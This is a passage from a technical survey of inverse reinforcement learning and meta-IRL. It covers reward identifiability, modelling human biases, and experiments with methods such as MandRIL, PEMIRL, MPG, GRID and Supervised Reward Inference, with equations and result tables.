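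Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger and more realistic errors. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. They changed the standard equation for optimal planning one part at a time to produce agents that were short-sighted, too optimistic, convinced they could control chance events, or irrational in some other way. An observer then inferred the agents' rewards from their behaviour using exact Bayesian inference. When it treated a systematically biased agent as noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise.

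Irrationality could help an observer infer an agent's reward if the observer had the correct model of it. Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. After 30 observed steps, every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer inferred the reward more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational agent. Their driving example shows why. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not it cares about speed, so an observer cannot tell whether it does. A short-sighted driver that likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

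This does not mean that biased people are generally easier to understand. Chan and colleagues compared the most favourable strength of each bias with perfect rationality, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The observer also had to know the bias in advance, so the benefit depends on having an accurate model of it.

### Watching in several environments

If the behaviour model is right, the observer can reduce the remaining ambiguity by watching the same agent in different environments. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two parts in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One part is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. The other part disappears if the observer sees optimal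 behaviour in a class of environments that covers every possible transition function. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) remark in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work had used data from one fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also found less ambiguity when they combined behaviour from several tasks.

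Several agents with the same reward can serve the same purpose, which is the setting of Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two noisy planners in one room want the same things but have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, which the observer knows. Each agent's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping with its own discount factor. A false candidate fits both agents only if there are potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that

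$$\gamma_1\Phi_1(s') - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2\Phi_2(s') - \Phi_2(s)$$

for every possible move from s to s′. The agents can stay where they are, so the equation must also hold when s′ = s, which makes Φ₂ a fixed multiple of Φ₁. Putting that multiple into the equation for a step to a neighbouring square gives Φ₁(s′) = Φ₁(s). The potential is therefore the same everywhere the agents can walk, and all that remains is a harmless constant. Neither agent would have been enough alone.

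The choice of environments matters as well as their number. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as white and grey floor tiles. If a room has no grey tiles, an agent's behaviour there cannot reveal how much it values them. More generally, they prove that unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity whenever a second environment can vary a combination of features that the first cannot. In their example of two small grids with the same kinds of tile in different layouts, a reward learned from the first grid works in both, but one learned from the second can fail in the first.

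Larian and colleagues turned this into a teaching algorithm. It first picks the training layouts that together constrain the reward most, then picks the most informative feedback within them. In tests on 6×6 grids, agents that planned with the resulting rewards did as well on ten held-out layouts as agents with the true reward. Spreading the same budget of feedback at random over the training layouts gave clearly worse results. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm used 4.3 layouts on average and the random method used 5.2, so the algorithm's advantage came from choosing better layouts.

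However, the teacher in these experiments already knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, and the held-out layouts come from the same random process as the training ones. A designer who controls a generator is in a similar position, and could use the method to choose rooms that make agents' goals easier to tell apart. Someone who watches real people usually cannot choose the rooms. No choice of rooms can distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R).

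### Averaging over the rewards that remain

An observer that cannot narrow the set any further still has to choose a reward from it. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known, but *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) shows that a uniform prior over rewards makes some behaviours more likely than others. Suppose a very patient agent can either wait in a hallway or enter a room with two games, which it can never leave. The rewards for waiting and for each game are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The agent stays in the hallway only if waiting has the highest of the three rewards, so even before anyone observes the agent, the prior gives a probability of two thirds that it will enter the room. With ten games, the probability is ten elevenths.

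Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a prior that gives every policy the same weight, and then take the average, or centroid, of all the rewards that fit the behaviour. The result is surprisingly simple. For a perfect planner, up to rescaling, it is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent takes action } a \text{ in state } s\\ 0 & \text{if it takes a different action there}\end{cases}$$

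in every state that the agent visits. For a maximum causal entropy agent, it is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes the action. An agent that plans with the centroid in the original environment does as well as one that plans with the true reward.

The formula for the perfect planner is the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate reward, which gives 1 for whatever the agent does, but it arises for a different reason. If the prior favours no policy over any other, averaging removes everything except the record of what the agent did. Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the consequences in a 10×10 grid where the arrow actions were reversed from the original environment, so that "right" moved left. Planning with the centroid produced agents that tried to repeat the original actions in the squares where those actions had been observed. That may be a sensible fallback, but someone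 who pressed "right" only to get to the other side would press "left" in the new grid. The prior may also favour some policies over others in the new environment, because Lazzati and Metelli build it from the original environment's transitions.

### Where a trained observer gets its answer

To do more than repeat what it saw, an observer needs a prior that favours some explanations over others. In meta-learning, this prior comes from the generator. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every room the observer has seen, their likelihoods are equal and cancel out of Bayes' theorem:

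$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

Suppose 90% of the agents in a generator's corridors want the orange object and 10% only dislike straying from the usual route, with penalties that make their behaviour identical. As with the nearest-taker, seeing more walks does not help. An ideal observer trained on labelled rewards keeps assigning 90% probability to wanting the orange object, while one trained on the opposite mixture keeps assigning 10%. Neither observer could beat the mismatched Bayesian baseline on the other generator's agents by interpreting the walks better, because both rewards produce the same walks.

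When the observer has to name the reward, a high score on a cross-generator test may therefore reflect a convention shared by the generators. If two research groups both write programs that reward agents for reaching objects, an observer can transfer from one program to the other because the groups share that convention, but people may not share it. When several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, the observer chooses among them as its training labels did, and it is right about a new agent only to the extent that the same choice is right for that agent.

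The labels also determine what the observer assumes about planning. If all the training agents pursue their rewards, the observer learns to ignore the possibility that an agent systematically acts against its reward. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it is safe to make about people. A generator must also include assumptions about how short-sighted people are and which of their choices are mistakes, and these are much less safe. Training a behaviour model from data does not remove the problem, because the learner still needs examples with known rewards, or some other assumption, to separate goals from mistakes.

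An observer that only predicts actions can ignore these ties while the rooms stay the same, because the tied rewards all lead to the same walk. But if the new door opens from A to C, an agent that wants the orange object goes through it, while an agent that is penalised for leaving the usual route does not. Their earlier walks were identical, so the observer's prediction depends on how common each kind of agent was in its training data.

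## Experiments on learning rewards from many tasks

When two rewards fit the same behaviour, the choice between them depends on the prior. The designers of a generator write this prior themselves, whereas multi-task IRL, an older line of research, estimates it from the demonstrations of a group of agents, assuming that their goals have something in common. The first meta-IRL algorithms developed from this idea in 2018 and 2019.

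### Estimating a prior from a group

The simplest approach sorts demonstrations into clusters. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses expectation–maximisation to cluster unlabelled trajectories from agents with different intentions. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to belong to each cluster, given the cluster's current reward function, and running IRL on each cluster to update that function. A new trajectory can then be matched to an existing cluster, which is faster than inferring its reward from scratch. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the method to learn a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combines Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always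 leaves some probability for a new cluster, so the number of clusters does not have to be fixed in advance.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, replace the clusters with a shared prior. They treat each demonstrator's reward function as a draw from an unknown distribution, and the observer estimates that distribution along with the individual rewards. Suppose an observer starts with a uniform belief about the share of agents that prefer orange to green, then watches nine agents, eight of which clearly prefer orange. Before a tenth agent moves, the probability that it prefers orange is (8 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 82%. The observer has learned this prior from the first nine agents, although someone still had to choose the uniform belief it started from.

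The algorithm of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf does the same for whole reward functions. It samples many possible populations, draws a reward and a reliability β for every demonstrator, and gives most weight to the samples that make all the demonstrations likely. They find the noisy planner awkward and hard to justify, so they also offer a model that specifies only how far the demonstrator's policy probably falls short of the best one, not which mistakes the demonstrator makes. This weaker assumption still excludes an agent that systematically works against its own reward.

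Multi-task IRL aims to explain the demonstrators in the data set. In meta-IRL, Xu and colleagues instead aim to use those demonstrators to learn a new demonstrator's reward quickly.

### Learning a starting point

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm MandRIL. It belongs to the gradient-based family and learns initial weights θ for a neural network that computes rewards from images. The behaviour model is maximum entropy, under which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The loss is the negative log probability of the demonstrations, and its derivative has a simple form:

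$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}[\mu(s,a)] - \mu_D(s,a).$$

Here $\mu_D(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrations visit a state and take an action there, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s,a)]$ is how often an agent that plans with the current reward would do so. Suppose this agent would end at the orange object half the time, while the demonstrator always does. The derivative at the orange object is then −0.5, so a step of gradient descent raises the reward there. Because a network computes the reward from pixels, the step also changes the reward of other things that look like the orange object.

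For each training task T, the algorithm splits the demonstrations into two sets. The inner update takes a gradient step on the first set, starting from the shared weights:

$$\phi_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_T^{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The outer update then checks how well the adjusted weights explain the second set, and changes the starting point so that the adjustment would have worked better:

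$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \sum_T \nabla_\theta L_T^{\text{test}}(\phi_T).$$

In these formulas α and β are step sizes (this β is not the reliability of a planner). The outer gradient takes a lot of computation because φ depends on θ through a planner, so the algorithm has to solve for the best policy under the current reward and then differentiate through that solution. For a new task, the algorithm takes gradient steps on the few demonstrations available. Xu and colleagues found that results kept improving for up to 20 steps, although training had used only one or a few.

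The starting point acts as a prior. For a loss that is quadratic in a single weight with curvature k, n gradient steps give

$$\phi_n = \phi^* + (1-\alpha k)^n(\theta - \phi^*),$$

where φ\* is the value that fits the demonstrations best. If αk is 0.1, the starting point keeps 90% of the influence after one step and 12% after 20. A Gaussian prior centred on θ would pull the estimate in the same way. Xu and colleagues note that this equivalence is exact only for quadratic losses and is a coarse approximation for deep networks. There is another difference from Bayesian inference. The loss averages over the demonstrations, so in the quadratic case the influence of the starting point depends on the number of steps and doesn't shrink automatically as demonstrations accumulate.

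The first test domain, SpriteWorld, is a grid of 400 squares seen from above, with pictures from the game StarCraft. Each task has three objects, one goal and two obstacles. Crossing an obstacle carries a penalty of 8, compared with 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The network trained on 1,000 tasks. For each of 32 test tasks, it adapted to demonstrations in one layout, and Xu and colleagues then scored the learned reward in another layout with the same objects. The score was the value lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

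MandRIL lost much less value than any alternative when given fewer than ten demonstrations. Two black-box meta-learners, which received the demonstrations as an extra input, fitted the demonstrated layout well but did badly in the new one. Pre-training one reward network on all tasks together, without optimising it for later adaptation, did worse than starting from random weights. Ordinary IRL from random weights was the strongest alternative and matched MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations.

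Xu and colleagues repeated the test with objects that had never appeared in training, which they call "out of domain", and MandRIL again did best. However, only the pictures were new. There was still one goal and two obstacles, and the agent still preferred dirt to grass, with the same penalties for each. The network therefore only had to learn which unfamiliar picture was the goal.

The second domain was a set of simulated houses, which the agent saw in first person through images with each object's type already labelled. In navigation tasks the agent had to reach an object or place, and in pick-and-place tasks it had to move an object to another place. There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses, with five demonstrations for each test task. Each score is the percentage of runs that succeeded. The agent planned with the learned reward in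 every method except behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions.

| Method | Pick-and-place, training houses | Navigation, training houses | Pick-and-place, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL from random weights | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL pre-trained on all tasks | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
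| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL's starting point is a poor reward function by itself, so it needs the demonstrations. It beats IRL from random weights by about ten percentage points on pick-and-place tasks in the training houses and eight in new ones, and by at most three on navigation. Xu and colleagues report overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in training houses and 82.6% in new ones, which are higher than its results on the two kinds of task imply. If the tasks are weighted in the proportions that fit the table's other four rows, MandRIL's overall rates would be about 72% and 80%, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for IRL from random weights.

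The new houses seem to have been no harder than the training houses, since even IRL from random weights, which learns nothing from the training houses, did better in the new ones. MandRIL also had help with the layout, because its planner, an ordinary algorithm, finds the route using an exact map of each house. The network only has to infer which things are worth reaching.

### Learning a code for each task

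Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed two of these requirements. Their algorithm, PEMIRL, doesn't need to know how the environment works, and nobody has to sort the training demonstrations by task. It belongs to the context-based family and trains three networks together:

- An inference network q(m | τ) reads a demonstration τ and produces a short code m, which should identify the task.
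- A reward network f(s, a, m) gives the reward of an action in a state, given the code.
- A policy π(a | s, m) learns to act on that reward by trial and error.

MandRIL compares the demonstrations with the behaviour of an exact planner. PEMIRL has no planner, so it compares them with the behaviour of its policy. It uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from a demonstrator and not from the policy:

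$$D(s,a,m) = \frac{e^{f(s,a,m)}}{e^{f(s,a,m)} + \pi(a\mid s,m)}.$$

Training the classifier adjusts f, while the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier misclassifies as a demonstrator's. With this form of D, training the policy this way is the same as maximising the reward f plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

If the policy ends up matching the demonstrators, the classifier can do no better than 50%. The formula then gives f = ln π, the logarithm of the probability of each action. This is also the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derive for maximum-entropy agents, and it only records what the agent did. Yu and colleagues follow earlier work by Fu and others and build f from two parts:

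$$f(s,a,s',m) = r(s,m) + \gamma h(s',m) - h(s,m).$$

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of ln π that concerns how to get to the goal. The remaining term r depends only on the current state. This resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the true reward also depends only on the state.

Nothing so far forces the reward network to use the code. It could ignore m and learn one average reward for all tasks. PEMIRL therefore also maximises the mutual information between codes and the behaviour they lead to:

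$$I(m;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(m\mid\tau) - \ln p(m)\big].$$

Suppose there are four equally likely goals. If the reward ignores the code, the agent's path carries no information about the code, and I is zero. If each code sends the agent to a different goal, the path reveals the code exactly, and I is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The true posterior p(m | τ) is too hard to compute, so the inference network approximates it. In each training round, the algorithm takes a code from a real demonstration, runs the policy with that code, and rewards the system when the inference network recovers the code from the new path.

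Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four physics simulations, with one demonstration for each test task. A point had to get round a barrier to a goal, a robot arm had to sweep an object to a target, and another arm had to push a mug to a target. These three simulations each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differed only in the position of the goal. The fourth had only two tasks, in which a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, so the inference network only had to distinguish two directions.

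On these tests PEMIRL did about as well as methods that learn a policy from the same demonstrations without recovering a reward. In the mug task, for example, its average return was −27.2, compared with −27.6 and −28.1 for two imitation methods and −23.4 for the expert. Inferring a reward has little advantage when the agent only has to repeat what it saw in the same environment.

The advantage appeared when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, or disabled and shortened two of the ant's legs, and then used the inferred reward to train a new policy in the changed environment. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

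| | Maze as in training | Maze with barrier moved | Healthy ant | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |
| Imitation policy | −6.7 | −28.6 | 219 | −28 |
| PEMIRL's own policy | −7.4 | −28.9 | 846 | −47 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | – | −9.0 | – | 153 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed as badly as the imitation policy, because both kept heading for the side where the gap used to be. The new policy nearly matched the expert in the maze and reached about half the expert's return with the disabled ant. This supports the old argument that a reward transfers better than copied behavior. When Yu and colleagues removed the mutual-information term in separate runs in the changed maze, the return fell from −14.1 to −39.2, so the code was important.

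However, the demonstration came from the original maze. The inference network never had to interpret an agent walking round a barrier in an unfamiliar place, so it inferred the goal from behaviour within its training distribution. The reward transferred to the new maze, where a reinforcement learner adapted with 5.4 million steps of practice. It would have needed about 4 million with the true reward.

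These experiments are small by current standards; PEMIRL's inference network and policy each had two layers of at most 128 units. The approach has still had successors. Liu and Zhang put SMILe, a 2019 method by Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, in the same context-based family. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* extends the task code to large crowds, where an agent's reward can also depend on how the whole population is distributed, just as a driver's best route depends on where the other drivers are. The learner succeeds if its inferred reward leads the crowd to the same equilibrium as the true reward. This criterion is sensible because many different rewards can lead to that equilibrium.

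### Practising on the target task

The most direct recent challenge to meta-IRL concerns its cost. Liu and Zhang assume that the learner has a few demonstrations of the task it must perform, many demonstrations of related tasks, and the chance to practise, but only on the target task. Their method, MPG, gives the agent a reward with two parts:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = d(s,a) + \lambda\,[p(s) - p(s')].$$

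The first part, d, comes from a classifier that estimates whether an expert at a demonstrated task would take a given step. The classifier is trained on the related tasks, with steps from other tasks and from the agent's own practice as negative examples. The second part uses an estimate, p, of how many steps the agent is from any state that an expert would visit. For example, an agent that has dropped a block gets a small reward for each move back towards such a state. Without discounting, the second part would be potential shaping, so if p were fixed it would guide the agent without changing which behaviour is best.

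Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. The learner received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. There were three related tasks for the maze, three for block stacking and ten for the robot arm. MPG succeeded in 81.2% of runs on average, while taking the best competitor on each task gives an average of 56.5%. Some of the individual comparisons are uncertain. For example, MPG scored 57.6% on locking a door, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 points either way, and the best competitor scored 52.0%.

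PEMIRL averaged only 11.0% in this comparison, even though it had access to training environments that the other methods lacked. Liu and Zhang attribute this to meta-training within a fixed budget, since PEMIRL has to learn to perform every task and only one counted here. It also started without the policy pre-trained on demonstrations that the other methods used, because such a policy can't take the task code as input. The result is good evidence against using meta-IRL when there is a single target task, but much weaker evidence about how well PEMIRL infers goals after full training.

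When Liu and Zhang removed the related demonstrations, performance fell in most environments to about the level of the distance term alone. In block stacking, success rose as the number of related tasks increased from two to four, then levelled off between four and eight. In lever pulling, extra tasks made almost no difference.

MPG's target tasks are new only in a limited sense. The classifier's training data includes the few target demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test an already trained observer on an agent it hasn't seen. The pool of 18 related robot-arm tasks also includes some that closely resemble the targets, such as closing a door when the target is opening one, and pressing a button when the target is pressing one behind a wall.

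Liu and Zhang state that MPG's learned reward can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the policy it was used to train. PEMIRL's experiment with the moved barrier depended on that kind of reuse. MPG's reward is better understood as a training aid for imitating an expert than as an estimate of what the expert wants.

### Separating shared goals from personal ones

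A population of agents can also reveal what its members have in common. People who cross a road have different destinations, but nearly all of them avoid being hit by cars. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, propose a method called GRID that splits each agent's reward into a general part and a specific part:

$$R^{(p)}(s,a) \approx R_g(s,a) + R_s(s,a,\omega^{(p)}),$$

where $\omega^{(p)}$ is a learned code for agent p. This is close in spirit to the shared prior of multi-task IRL, but GRID does not infer anyone's reward from behaviour. It takes the reward values as given, either from the simulator or from an IRL algorithm that has already run. In the experiments they came from the simulator.

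The equation does not determine the split, since one can add any function of s and a to the general part and subtract it from every specific part. The general part could even be zero. Chang and colleagues prevent this with a loss term that favours a large general part and by making the specific network much smaller. When they removed both constraints, the general part went to zero. When they restored only the loss term, some of the shared structure ended up in the specific parts.

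Their simplest test shows how much the answer depends on such choices. Three agents had the rewards cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, and GRID recovered cos x as the general part, up to a constant. That is the natural answer, but the data can't rule out a general part of cos x + x with specific parts of 0, −x and −2x, which add up to the same rewards. In a small grid world with lava, where three agents collected wood, stone and diamonds, GRID correctly assigned the lava penalty to the general part and the materials to the specific parts.

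The main experiment used a simulated four-lane motorway. Three agents shared a reward for driving fast and a penalty for crashing, and each also preferred one of the first three lanes. Chang and colleagues trained a new driver on only the general part of the reward. It lasted 37.9 steps on average before the episode ended, compared with 31.7 for behavioural cloning, 30.4 for an IRL method that learned a single reward from all the demonstrations, and 33.0 for the agents that had supplied the data. It also used the four lanes almost equally, while the behavioural cloning and IRL drivers drifted towards the middle of the three preferred lanes.

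GRID had an important advantage in this comparison because it had access to the agents' rewards, while the competing methods had only their actions. The next test shows more clearly what the split adds. Chang and colleagues retrained each driver to prefer the fourth lane, which no agent had preferred before, and gave it no further reward for speed or safety. GRID's driver then earned a general reward of 34.9. A driver originally trained to prefer the first lane, using the true reward and no split, earned 34.0, a difference well within the margin of error. This second driver spent somewhat less time in the fourth lane than GRID's (30% of the maximum possible steps, compared with 35%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on a correct reward for speed and safety.

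The researchers supplied the new preference, for the fourth lane, as a reward, so nobody had to infer it. The experiment tests whether a driver can take on a new goal without forgetting how to drive safely, but not whether an observer could recognise that goal in someone else.

### Faster inference inside a family

The tests by Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are the most relevant of these experiments for an observer of unfamiliar agents. Both show that experience with related tasks can replace some of the demonstrations a learner would otherwise need. A fitted prior is enough to explain this, since a good prior helps most when evidence is scarce and matters less as demonstrations accumulate. The SpriteWorld results follow this pattern, with IRL from random weights catching up at about 20 demonstrations. However, a transferable skill could produce the same curve. Distinguishing the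 two explanations would require agents from outside the family, and Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that there are none.

The inference problems were also partly easy because the demonstrators were competent and, in most of the tasks, an observer could identify the goal from where the demonstration ended. In SpriteWorld, all the costs are the same in every task, so the only unknown is which of three objects is the goal. An observer that could locate the objects would only need to check where the walk ended. The endpoint also reveals the goal position in PEMIRL's maze and its two robot-arm tasks, and the ant's direction is visible from its first few steps. None of these tasks requires the observer to weigh a long detour against a nearby alternative. The difficulty is in recognising objects from pixels and controlling a simulated body, so a method that relied on such shortcuts could also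 score well.

The two algorithms would probably fail in different ways outside the task families they were trained on. Suppose an agent in SpriteWorld prefers grass to dirt. MandRIL starts from a network trained only on the opposite preference, but it then runs ordinary IRL, which could reverse the preference given enough demonstrations and gradient steps. PEMIRL keeps its reward network fixed after training and adapts only by choosing a code. Every code it learned in the maze stands for a place to approach. If a new agent is trying to avoid a place, the inference network will still produce a code, and the reward network will probably assign reward for going somewhere.

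## Experiments with labelled goals and imperfect demonstrators

The demonstrators behind MandRIL and PEMIRL were good at their tasks, but people often aren't, and their mistakes tend to go in the same direction each time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer that allows only for random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. If it had first watched students whose goals it knew, it could have learned that they usually underestimate how long work will take.

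### Learning how an agent plans

Shah and colleagues treat a planner as a function that takes a room and a reward function and returns a policy. They model it with a value iteration network, whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm. The algorithm calculates how much reward an agent can get from each square by repeatedly passing values between neighbouring squares. The network does ten rounds of this with adjustable weights, so it can also learn a particular way of planning badly, such as ignoring distant rewards.

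Gradient descent can then use known rewards to adjust the weights until the network reproduces the agents' policies, or keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the one observed. The first algorithm of Shah and colleagues does both in turn, fitting the planner to 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferring the rewards behind another 1,000.

The second algorithm works without known rewards by assuming that the agents are close to optimal. It first trains the planner network on 7,000 simulated optimal agents and uses it to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 policies from the biased agents.

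The agents moved around 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. One agent was optimal and five had biases. A myopic agent planned only a short way ahead. An overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping, so it walked close to penalties, while an underconfident one made long detours around them. The last two were hyperbolic discounters, which overvalue whatever is close in time. The naive one did not foresee that a small reward would tempt it once the reward was near, and gave in. The sophisticated one foresaw this and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

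Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network only on optimal agents or only on unbiased noisy planners, which amounts to assuming one of the two usual behaviour models. They also tried an exact planner that assumed optimality. The table averages their results over the agents with and without noise.

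| Planner used for inference | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on unbiased noisy planners | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network fitted with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network fitted without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact optimal planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

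Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the gain comes from correctly assuming whether the agent is noisy. Someone who knew only whether an agent was noisy could choose the matching network from the first two rows and average 85.7%. Learning the bias itself helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the first algorithm recovered about 99% of the reward, compared with about 76% for the better of the two fixed assumptions.

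With optimal agents, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the first algorithm, which replaces that planner with a network, recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. For every agent without noise, the exact planner beat both algorithms, even though it ignored the biases. The scoring probably helped the exact planner. As Shah and colleagues suggest for the network trained on optimal agents, a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, and going there and staying is enough for a nearly perfect score.

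The first two rows are also a small cross-generator test, because the network learned to plan from one kind of agent and then had to interpret another. On noisy agents, the network trained on optimal agents scored 47.4%, almost the same as the 48.1% of an exact planner with the same wrong assumption. Their scores are also close for individual agents, for example 8.5% and 8.7% for the unbiased noisy planner. The network seems to act as a fitted prior that carries over its training assumption. The exact planner isn't quite the mismatched Bayesian baseline, since it searches for one best-fitting reward instead of computing a posterior. The result is also likely by design, because this network's weights are fixed once it starts to infer rewards.

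An observer that only predicts actions can do so well while inferring the wrong rewards. Shah and colleagues ran a version of the second algorithm without the initial training on optimal agents. In grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, more than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The planner and the inferred rewards had adapted to each other without the rewards matching the agent's true rewards, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the actions, although the rewards inferred with it earned 98.1% of the maximum.

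Shah and colleagues stress that they used simple problems and simulated agents. They also consider it a strong assumption that an agent has the same bias in every task, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. They trained the network on one bias at a time and tested it on the same bias. They also gave it each agent's full policy, including what the agent would do in squares it might never visit. As a next step, they suggest using meta-learning to learn a prior over planners.

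### Predicting the reward directly

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, leaves out the planner. It learns from examples in which each task comes with some behaviour and some states labelled with their true reward. The training objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S,\,f(T_1,\dots,T_N)) - R(S)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $T_1,\dots,T_N$ are recorded runs by one agent, R is that agent's reward function, and S is a state drawn at random. The runs contain only what a camera might record, without the agent's actions. The task encoder f turns the runs into a list of 256 numbers. In f, a transformer encodes each run, and a second network combines the encodings, ignoring the order of the runs. The reward network g takes the 256 numbers and a state and predicts the reward in that state. Neither f nor g has a built-in model of planning.

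The labels should cover every state a robot might visit when it later learns to earn the predicted reward. The labelled states need not appear in the runs, which only have to identify the task.

With squared error, the best prediction is the average reward under the posterior. In the earlier population, one agent in five always goes to the nearest object. If each agent's reward is 1 for its preferred object and 0 for the other, the ideal SRI network predicts 0.83 for green and 0.17 for orange after an agent takes the nearby green object. Planning with these averages maximises expected reward, because the total reward of any plan is a sum of the rewards along the way. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for small discrete problems, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. A prediction of 0.83 could also mean that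 the agent certainly values green at 0.83, so an assistant couldn't use it to decide when to ask a question.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards converge to these posterior averages and the resulting policies approach the highest expected return possible given the demonstrations. They assume bounded returns, a continuous reward function, a network that can represent the answer, training that finds the lowest possible loss, and labels that cover all states. If every predicted reward is within δ of the posterior average, the policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error δ of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

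The most important assumption here is that training and test examples come from the same joint distribution of rewards and behaviour. The proof guarantees accurate predictions only for runs that this distribution can produce. The theorem allows any behaviour, however strange, provided it is strange in the same way in training and use.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of SRI on the grids of Shah and colleagues. This version mapped a full policy directly to a reward for each square. For all twelve kinds of agent, it scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the first algorithm of Shah and colleagues. The large loss in the earlier study was therefore due to the network planner and was not an unavoidable result of learning biases from data. However, this test used the same lenient score. Agents on these grids could choose to stay where they were, so a network might score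 well by finding the squares where the policy is to stay, without relating the rest of the policy to a goal.

### Robots that gesture or reach for the wrong place

The main experiments used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the reach task, the hand has to get to a point in space, and in the pick-and-place task, it has to carry an object there. Each training set had 1,280 tasks with different goal positions, and each task came with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. After SRI had inferred a reward for a new goal, a reinforcement learner trained on that reward for 5 or 10 million steps. The score is 1 if the hand or object ends at the goal, 0 if it ends as far away as it started, and negative if it ends further away.

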